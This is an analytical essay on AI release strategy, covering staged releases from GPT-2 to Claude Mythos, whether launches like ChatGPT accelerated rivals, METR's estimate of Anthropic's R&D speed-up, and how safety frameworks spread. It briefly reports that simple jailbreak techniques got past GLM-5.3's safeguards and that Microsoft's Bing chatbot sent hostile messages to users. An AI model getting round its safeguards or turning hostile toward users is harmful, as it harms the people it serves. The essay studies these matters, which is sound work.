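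Machine-written texts became harder to detect as the models grew. A simple program could tell the smallest version's texts from human ones with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy was only 74% for the largest version. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% for the largest version. Even that gives weak protection when such texts are rare. If 1% of the posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be written by humans.

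Detectors trained on a large version's texts also worked on smaller versions, but those trained on a small version's texts did worse on larger ones. This is a problem for any strategy that releases weaker versions first, because defenders who practise on them may be poorly prepared for the strong one. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing sample texts from all four versions, so researchers could train detectors on the largest model's writing six months before they could download the model.

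The buffer ended before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before its final release. They did so partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Persuading people not to publish can therefore lengthen a buffer, but only if it works on everyone able to build the model.

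The early stages of OpenAI's GPT-2 release may have made the model easier to copy. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version, so motivated people could reproduce the larger ones. OpenAI was also largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, so it staged the release without knowing how soon others would have a comparable model.

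Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, and he is probably right about the model's effects. A similar model was public from August, and by November OpenAI had still found no significant move towards misuse in its monitoring. But acting on the worry may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know in February how people would use GPT-2. It found out partly by releasing the model in stages.

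In March 2025, Miles Brundage replied to OpenAI that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. The 2019 report supports his view, since OpenAI published one version, studied how people used it, and used the findings in deciding about the next. Some critics in 2019 had suspected a publicity stunt, but Brundage wrote in posts quoted by Nolan that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

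The dispute matters mainly for what developers do the next time they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. They should want more evidence of danger before delaying a release if caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, but should be willing to delay again if it was a sensible precaution with few downsides. The delay seems sensible to me, because researchers could use smaller versions during the nine months they waited for the largest one, and it produced real knowledge. However, GPT-2 is not evidence that such a delay protects anyone, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to do harm with it.

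### DALL-E 2: controls that stayed on one company's servers

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. People had to join a waiting list to use it. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data, prohibited violent, sexual and political images, and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Because the model ran only on OpenAI's servers, the company could also watch for misuse and close accounts.

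Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. It also staged its release, offering a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI officially published them that month, about four and a half months after OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2. Anyone with a suitable computer could now generate images without a waiting list and switch off the model's filter.

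OpenAI's controls may have worked well for DALL-E 2, but they didn't apply to images from Stable Diffusion. Preparations by other organizations would have stayed useful after Stable Diffusion came out. For example, newspapers could have changed how they check photographs, and social networks could have made it easier for people to report fake pictures of themselves. A waiting list gives organizations time to make such changes, but doesn't prompt them to. OpenAI dropped the list at the end of September, five weeks after the official release of Stable Diffusion.

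### Claude Mythos: a buffer with a real threat

The danger from Claude Mythos was much more concrete, because models of this class can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to Amodei, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access, and Amodei counts the delay among Anthropic's commercial sacrifices.

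Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. It gave about 50 organizations access to the model, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said that capabilities like the model's would soon spread, potentially to people who were not committed to using them safely.

Some experts doubted that Mythos was special. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly rejected the claim that it was better than other models at finding flaws. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models build exploits, and found a major advance. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

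OpenAI nearly matched the model within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. A difference of one attempt means little, so the two models were about equal on this test. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model and OpenAI could still block hackers from using it, so its arrival shortened Anthropic's lead more than it shortened the buffer.

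Governments did not use the time particularly well. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. The US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two newer models: Fable 5, which is for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and goes only to vetted organizations. In late June, officials were still debating how Anthropic should release them.

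The buffer ended with another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The company announced it in mid-August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Two weeks is very short for this purpose, since Anthropic had found that patching a single serious flaw takes about that long on average.

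At building working exploits, GLM-5.3 had come much closer to April's Mythos Preview than to June's Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at identifying flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but was clearly worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

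GLM-5.3 had weak protection against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also warned in July that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

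The length of the Mythos buffer depended on who was preparing:

- **Anthropic's own staff** had at least six months, from February until Z.ai published the weights at the end of August.
- **The first 50 or so partners** had a little under five months from the announcement in April.
- **About 150 organizations** that Anthropic added on 2 June, including providers of power, water and healthcare, had less than three months.
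- **Everyone else** got the warning in April, but no access to a Mythos-class model until June at the earliest.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model of roughly this class, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out in less than three. The forecast may still prove correct, since it was about many developers, but an attacker needs only one open model. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did much worse in July. It never achieved the most severe type of break-in on a set of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models averaged 20 such break-ins with their safeguards off. A single company's training decisions can therefore shorten a buffer by months.

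### What defenders fixed

By late May, Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Users are protected only once a flaw is fixed, and partners fixed flaws at very different speeds.

Companies that controlled their own code did well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with a weaker Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. At one bank, the model also helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

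Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

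Schneier criticized both the small number of patches and Anthropic's refusal to publish details. Anthropic had already addressed the first point, saying that developers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and that most of that time had not yet passed. It added that some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that the low number reflected a real problem, because Mythos was adding work for people who already had too much.

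The second criticism is harder to resolve because publishing details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but withholding them means that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for how dangerous the flaws are. In May, Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules so that partners could publish their findings (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). This also let knowledge spread beyond the partners before the buffer ended.

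The May figures leave out the last three months of the buffer, when maintainers probably fixed many more flaws. In September, Fasano and colleagues still described Glasswing's achievement by the number of vulnerabilities found, more than 10,000, rather than the number fixed. A patch also protects only the people who install it. Hospitals and small firms may take months to install it, and in the meantime an attacker can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

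Hurried repairs can also cause damage. After a series of technology outages in November 2026, the US director of national intelligence said one at the National Security Agency (NSA) was caused by patches for flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

Some of the benefit did not require early access to Mythos. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The April announcement may have been as useful to them as access to Mythos, since it gave them a reason to look for flaws with the tools they already had.

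Access was also very narrow compared with the need. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members. The programme could still protect many people outside it, because its members maintain software that others rely on. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

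### The attacks that followed

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

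The weights of GLM-5.3 came out just before the rise, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused it. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This fits Saxe's view that attackers can do a lot without frontier models. Blanco reports that by 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence that the model played no part, because someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer.

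Lack of skill may also have held attackers back for a while. In June, a security expert said that attackers could not yet use AI on the massive scale they wanted, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If they learned how over the summer, attacks could have risen in September even without a better model.

Defenders fixed many flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, but attacks still rose afterwards. Neither fact shows whether holding Mythos back helped. The fixes mattered only if attackers would otherwise have found and used those flaws, and if enough people installed the patches in time. Without Glasswing, a flaw might have stayed undiscovered for years or forever, or a maintainer might have removed it by chance.

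The rise in attacks has the same problem in reverse. The relevant comparison is with the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February, or had built it and told nobody. Suppose that successful attacks rose from 100 to 150 a month. If they would have risen to 250 without the early work, that work prevented two thirds of the increase. If they would have risen to 150 anyway, it prevented nothing. (These numbers are invented, and I know of no good estimate.)

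Most of the reported attacks also tested a different kind of preparation from Glasswing's, which was to look for unknown flaws in important software. The British agency was describing attacks that ordinary precautions would have stopped. An organization that doesn't require a second proof of identity at login remains exposed no matter how many flaws Mozilla fixes in Firefox. Several more months of restricted access to Mythos would probably have done little for such organizations, because they had already neglected long-standing advice.

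A better test would compare how often attackers used the flaws Mythos found that defenders patched before the end of August with how often they used similar ones patched later. Maintainers probably fix the most dangerous flaws first, so researchers would have to adjust for that to avoid underestimating the benefit of early patching. Anthropic and its partners already have most of the necessary data. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, I think Glasswing probably made the partners' own products safer, but it is very uncertain whether it reduced the overall harm from AI-assisted attacks.

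### Cryptography: a warning without the model

When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026, they withheld the names of the affected algorithms as well as the models and methods. They said in a joint statement that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

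Some defenders got an earlier start than the public. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This confirmation matters because the public cannot check a weakness that nobody has described. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

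OpenAI's sample texts of May 2019 similarly let researchers prepare for a model they could not yet use. The cryptography announcement contains much less information. An organization can learn from it what to move to, but not which of its systems to move first, so one with thousands of old devices could waste months replacing the ones that were never in danger.

This buffer has not ended, and its length is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, so another developer with an equally strong model could probably find them too. Others can also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. If open models caught up in mathematics as quickly as AISI found them catching up in hacking, they would reach this level between April and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch. AISI did not test this kind of mathematical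 research, and it measured the lag from a model's release, so the true date could be considerably earlier or later.

Switching to a new standard in time may not prevent all the harm. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded messages sent before the switch could read them later.

### The buffers compared

| Case | Buffer | Preparation | What ended the buffer | What the case shows |
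|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 2019** | About 6 months | Detection tools; research on misuse and credibility | Two Brown graduates published a similar model | Staged release can produce useful research, but few attackers put the preparation to the test |
| **DALL-E 2, 2022** | About 4½ months | Mostly controls on OpenAI's own service | Stability AI's weights leaked and then came out officially | One developer's controls do not prepare society for another's open model |
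| **Claude Mythos, 2026** | At least 6 months for Anthropic, under 5 for its first partners | More than 10,000 serious flaws found; fast repairs at some companies, slow ones in open-source software | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights | Early access speeds up the search for flaws more than their repair; its effect on attacks is unknown |
| **Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026** | Still running | Governments and both developers speed up the move to newer standards | Nothing publicly known so far | A warning can start preparation without a release if a replacement already exists |

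## Whether release and competition speed up AI development

Both companies' claims fail if release and competition speed up AI development too much. The launch of ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a release that made rivals hurry.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Competitors learned from the launch how many people wanted a chatbot, which alarmed Google because people might ask one instead of using its search engine. They learned little about what was technically possible, because developers could already use models of similar ability.

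Three weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings to prioritize a response. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai later said that he hadn't used the phrase himself, but he didn't deny that somebody had. A New York Times story reprinted by the Deccan Herald reported that Pichai called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who approved plans to put more chatbot features into the search engine. It also reported that Google intended to present more than 20 new products in 2023. In internal slides, Google listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as toxicity and misinformation instead of preventing them.

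*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how competitors tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" for this purpose. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot version of its search engine Bing a day later. Bard made a factual error in Google's advertisement. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations with Bing because the chatbot had sent hostile messages to some users.

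This is fairly direct evidence against the last step in the argument for iterative deployment, that release does not shorten the time available, but it is easy to overstate. Google executives met to review the company's plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the products on their list included an image editor and a wallpaper maker for phones. Google is very unlikely to have invented these in response to a chatbot. It had also already built LaMDA, a possible rival to ChatGPT, and let a small number of people use it. ChatGPT seems mainly to have made Google more willing to release what it had.

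ChatGPT's effect on investment may have been more important. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders had earlier turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model. ChatGPT's launch helped prompt them to merge Google's two AI laboratories and build Gemini. By December 2025, Gemini was doing so well that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

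### What Anthropic gained by holding Claude back

Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had the first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back because it worried about starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

*Decoding Intentions* treats this as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that would hurt the sender if it failed to follow through. Outsiders learn more about a company's intentions from what it gives up than from what it says. Anthropic gave up future revenue, which CSET calls an installment cost. The paper contrasts the delay with OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-4, which was overshadowed by the rush that followed ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

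The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to make a real sacrifice, but it is less clear whether the delay slowed anyone down. Anthropic trained the model in spring 2022, and OpenAI started the chatbot boom that November. If an early release of Claude would have set off the same boom, Anthropic's restraint postponed it by about half a year at most. The effect would have been smaller if Claude had needed several more months of work before the public could use it, or if a little-known company had attracted less attention.

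The example also came too late to influence OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Anthropic explained the delay in its March 2023 essay, after Google and Microsoft had announced their chatbots. A company that holds back a model in secret may avoid provoking its rivals, but it can't show them that restraint is possible until it discloses the delay.

### The forecast OpenAI commissioned

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*, which discussed acceleration. OpenAI was particularly concerned that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

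OpenAI also asked a group of forecasters how changes to the timing of GPT-4's launch, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of this risk. It chose them for their track record in forecasting competitions, so they were not necessarily experts in AI. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

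OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting another six months. It held a livestreamed demonstration and gave paying ChatGPT users access the same day. It described the release as a balance between minimizing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. The choice may have been reasonable, but OpenAI didn't publish how much acceleration the forecasters expected or which indicators they predicted. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much another six months' delay would have slowed the field.

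OpenAI doubted that quiet publicity would do much to keep rivals from speeding up, because it had learned from recent launches that the effect is limited when a capability is new and easy to use. ChatGPT fits this description, since OpenAI had presented it modestly and users spread the news themselves. If OpenAI is right, a developer that wants to avoid provoking its rivals has to limit access as well as publicity. But wide access to ChatGPT finally made schools and lawmakers react, as well as starting the race.

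In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. It called its methods for forecasting acceleration experimental and said it was working on better ones.

### Whether an early start uses up spare computing power

Even if early releases speed up the field, OpenAI has argued that this could be safer. In its 2023 essay, it wrote that a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, is easier to make safe. It also argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI arrives soon, because less unused computing power (which AI researchers call a compute overhang) will have built up by then.

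Suppose that the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year. If developers always use all of it, each year's largest model takes twice as much computing power to train as the last, and people get to know each model along the way. If all developers stop for five years and then use all the computing power they can afford, the next model takes 32 times as much as the one before, and society faces a sudden jump.

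The argument assumes that computing power would grow just as fast without an AI boom, which now looks doubtful. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $15 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 and $115 billion two years later. Revenue also depends on prices, so it is only a rough guide to computing power, but it's very hard to believe that anyone would have bought this many chips for other purposes. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres over four years.

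In the example, suppose the boom makes affordable computing power triple every year instead of doubling. After five years of steady development, the largest model takes 243 times as much computing power as at the start. After a five-year pause without a boom, it takes 32 times as much. The steady path has no sudden jump, but it leads to a much more powerful system by the same date. OpenAI's argument is about how smoothly AI advances, and it leaves out how advanced AI will be when society has to cope with it.

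A boom may not even remove the overhang. Many of the new chips run existing models for customers, and their owners could switch them to training a new model or running thousands of AI researchers. If somebody finds a much better training method, all those chips are immediately available for it. This matters more now that progress depends less on using more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR, in its recent study of Anthropic, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration.

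### How Anthropic came to lead

In 2023, Anthropic still said that it did not want to speed up AI progress. In *Core views on AI safety*, it gave this as the reason it generally didn't publish its work on improving capabilities. Many people who followed the company believed that it planned to stay slightly behind the best public models, and some had heard this from its staff.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly promised such restraint. In a pitch deck for investors that leaked in 2023, it even predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on common tests, some people who had expected it to hold back felt misled.

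Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a team that built tools for its researchers. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Then it wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time, people at the company came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was acceptable and even desirable.

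Zarkesh attributes this to a well-meant argument. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and any decision that would risk its lead needs a very strong justification. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to distrust its competitors, because the more charitably it judges them, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration. OpenAI's Charter has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to AGI first, but a company that distrusts its rivals will rarely decide that one qualifies.

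In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI and had managed two profitable quarters in a row. Two months later, Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This is fairly strong evidence that the effect exists, because the admission went against his own interest. He added in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward without leading, though less powerfully. He didn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying slightly behind or how much less it would accelerate the field, and one would need both estimates to decide whether leading is worth it.

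### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

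METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this mainly on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

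The estimate depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4, possibly because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. Todd had raised a similar possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after the release of Claude Mythos. Anthropic had been lagging on the public version of the index, so some of its apparent acceleration might have been catching up. He also suggested that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power for one model and could not keep increasing it at that rate.

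Later data made it less likely that the apparent acceleration was a fluke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. He adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its findings.

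Researchers can also work faster without speeding up progress by the same amount. Anthropic said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed with him. Even if he is right, researchers who produce twice as much do not improve models twice as fast if they are waiting for chips or running out of good ideas.

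The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This fits its 2023 policy of not publishing capabilities work and suggests that it still tries to avoid speeding up the field through what it publishes, though a company protecting trade secrets would make the same redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

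### A company's own speed and its effect on others

METR measured how much faster Anthropic had become, which can differ a lot from how much sooner the world reaches a capability because of Anthropic.

Suppose Anthropic would have reached some capability in twelve months at its old speed but now needs only six, while OpenAI will get there in eight months whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic has gained six months, but the capability appears only two months sooner than it would have without Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic instead makes OpenAI finish in five months, the capability appears three months sooner, and the date depends on Anthropic's influence on OpenAI rather than on Anthropic's own speed.

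If only the leading developer speeds up, the adaptation buffer could even lengthen. A new capability would appear earlier but would not become widely available any sooner, so defenders would have more time to prepare if the leader warned them. The extra time would help little if the main danger came from the leader's own model.

Zarkesh names three ways in which Anthropic has sped up the race:

- **Advancing the frontier:** Anthropic builds models that nobody else has yet.
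- **Distillation in China:** Developers can train their own models on another model's answers, which is cheaper than working everything out for themselves. This requires access to the stronger model, so a release makes it much easier.
- **Pressure on rivals:** Competition from Anthropic pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

METR's findings bear only on the first. The other two are about influence, and Zarkesh gives no dates or amounts for them. As a former insider, he is a good witness to how Anthropic's thinking changed. He is less well placed to say what caused decisions at OpenAI and Google, although he has talked with many employees of other AI companies since he left. His letter also credits Anthropic for its safety research, transparency and several recent sacrifices.

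*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early defence of the company, argued that progress on alignment and better norms in the field could in principle outweigh the harm from acceleration. It also noted that faster progress in language models would not bring AGI closer if AGI required something else. The second point is now much weaker because language models help to build their successors.

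### Whether rivals would have moved anyway

Both companies can reply that their rivals would have done the same without them. For ChatGPT, this is partly true, since somebody would surely have launched a popular chatbot before long. Google had LaMDA, Microsoft was working on a chatbot for Bing, and the startups You.com and Perplexity were already offering search through a chatbot.

But whether ChatGPT sped up Google's chatbot depends on when Google would otherwise have released one. If it would have done so in 2024, OpenAI brought the release forward by about a year. Google's change to its reviews suggests that ChatGPT brought it forward by at least some months, since a company doesn't create a fast track for products it was going to launch at the same time anyway. The evidence that ChatGPT sped up work on the underlying models is much weaker, because Google had its own reasons to build larger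 ones.

For Anthropic, the answer also depends on whether one imagines the whole company absent or only one of its investors. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion on LessWrong, one of Anthropic's early investors argued that the founders would have had no more trouble raising the same amount without him. He may well be right, but that would show only that his own investment made little difference, not that OpenAI would have moved just as fast if Anthropic had never existed.

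Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic and OpenAI were "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. The comparison is less useful because the two companies affect each other by competing for the same customers and researchers.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, another online discussion, suggests asking how much Anthropic's research leaks to others and how many companies are seriously trying to automate AI research. If OpenAI has only two or three real competitors, removing one could relieve much of the pressure on it. If it has ten, the others would probably keep it moving. Several kinds of evidence could help to estimate the difference:

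- **Plans from before and after a launch:** Google's product schedule of early November 2022, next to its slides of January 2023, would show which dates moved. OpenAI's schedules before and after a major Claude release could show the same for Anthropic. Companies are unlikely to publish these, but courts and legislatures can demand documents.
- **Uneven changes inside a rival:** If competition from Claude speeds up OpenAI, projects that compete directly with Claude, such as coding agents, should gain staff and computing power sooner than others. If all of OpenAI's projects speed up together, a common cause such as better AI assistance is more likely.
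- **The same measurement at several companies:** METR could repeat its assessment at OpenAI and Google and check whether their progress sped up shortly after Anthropic's releases or had already done so. OpenAI took a step towards such comparisons in November 2026 when it published how well its models predict text.
- **Copied methods:** Developers can look for signs that a rival has trained on their models' answers, and researchers can measure how soon unpublished techniques turn up elsewhere. Very fast copying would mean that the leader's research speeds up everyone.
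- **Forecasts with dates:** Before a launch, forecasters could predict when rivals will release comparable models, both with the launch and without it. Only one of these predictions can come true, but forecasters who are usually right about what happens deserve more trust about what would have happened.

OpenAI already has forecasts of this last kind, which it collected before releasing GPT-4. It could publish them along with what later happened to each indicator. After more than three years, commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

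## How safety frameworks spread from company to company

If Anthropic has sped up the field, it has to make up for that through the safety practices it leads others to adopt. The best-documented of these practices is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by December 2025 eleven other companies had one. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI, but most of the others published theirs only after governments persuaded companies to promise them by a fixed date.

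### Four ways a practice can spread

Political scientists face a similar puzzle when one government after another adopts the same policy. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for four mechanisms:

- **Learning:** A city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- **Competition:** A city adopts or avoids a policy because of the business it could gain from its neighbours or lose to them.
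- **Imitation:** A city copies another that it wants to resemble, whether or not the policy works.
- **Coercion:** A higher level of government imposes a policy or applies pressure.

They illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with two children. One keeps away from a hot stove after seeing somebody touch it, while the other jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

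The routes Amodei describes fit this scheme fairly well. Safety techniques Anthropic publishes can spread by learning, and the contest for recruits and customers is a form of competition. Media attention could lead to imitation if a company copies a respected rival for the sake of its own reputation. Public information about risks can lead to coercion if it persuades governments to make rules. Anthropic's conduct may therefore have helped bring about a government deadline, so such a deadline is not automatically evidence against Amodei's claim.

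Learning in the strict sense can hardly explain the early frameworks. Until May 2025, Anthropic had not activated the stricter safeguards that its policy requires for dangerous models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published their frameworks by then, so they couldn't have based them on how the central part of Anthropic's policy worked in practice. At most, they could have learned that a company can publish such a policy without obvious harm to its business.

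If competition spread the frameworks, Anthropic's closest rivals should have adopted them first. Imitators should also have moved early, because Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation fades sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms. Coercion should produce a cluster of frameworks around a deadline, including some from companies that hardly compete with Anthropic. The mechanisms can also work together. For example, when a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, a city council can learn from the results and worry less about losing diners if it does the same.

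### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

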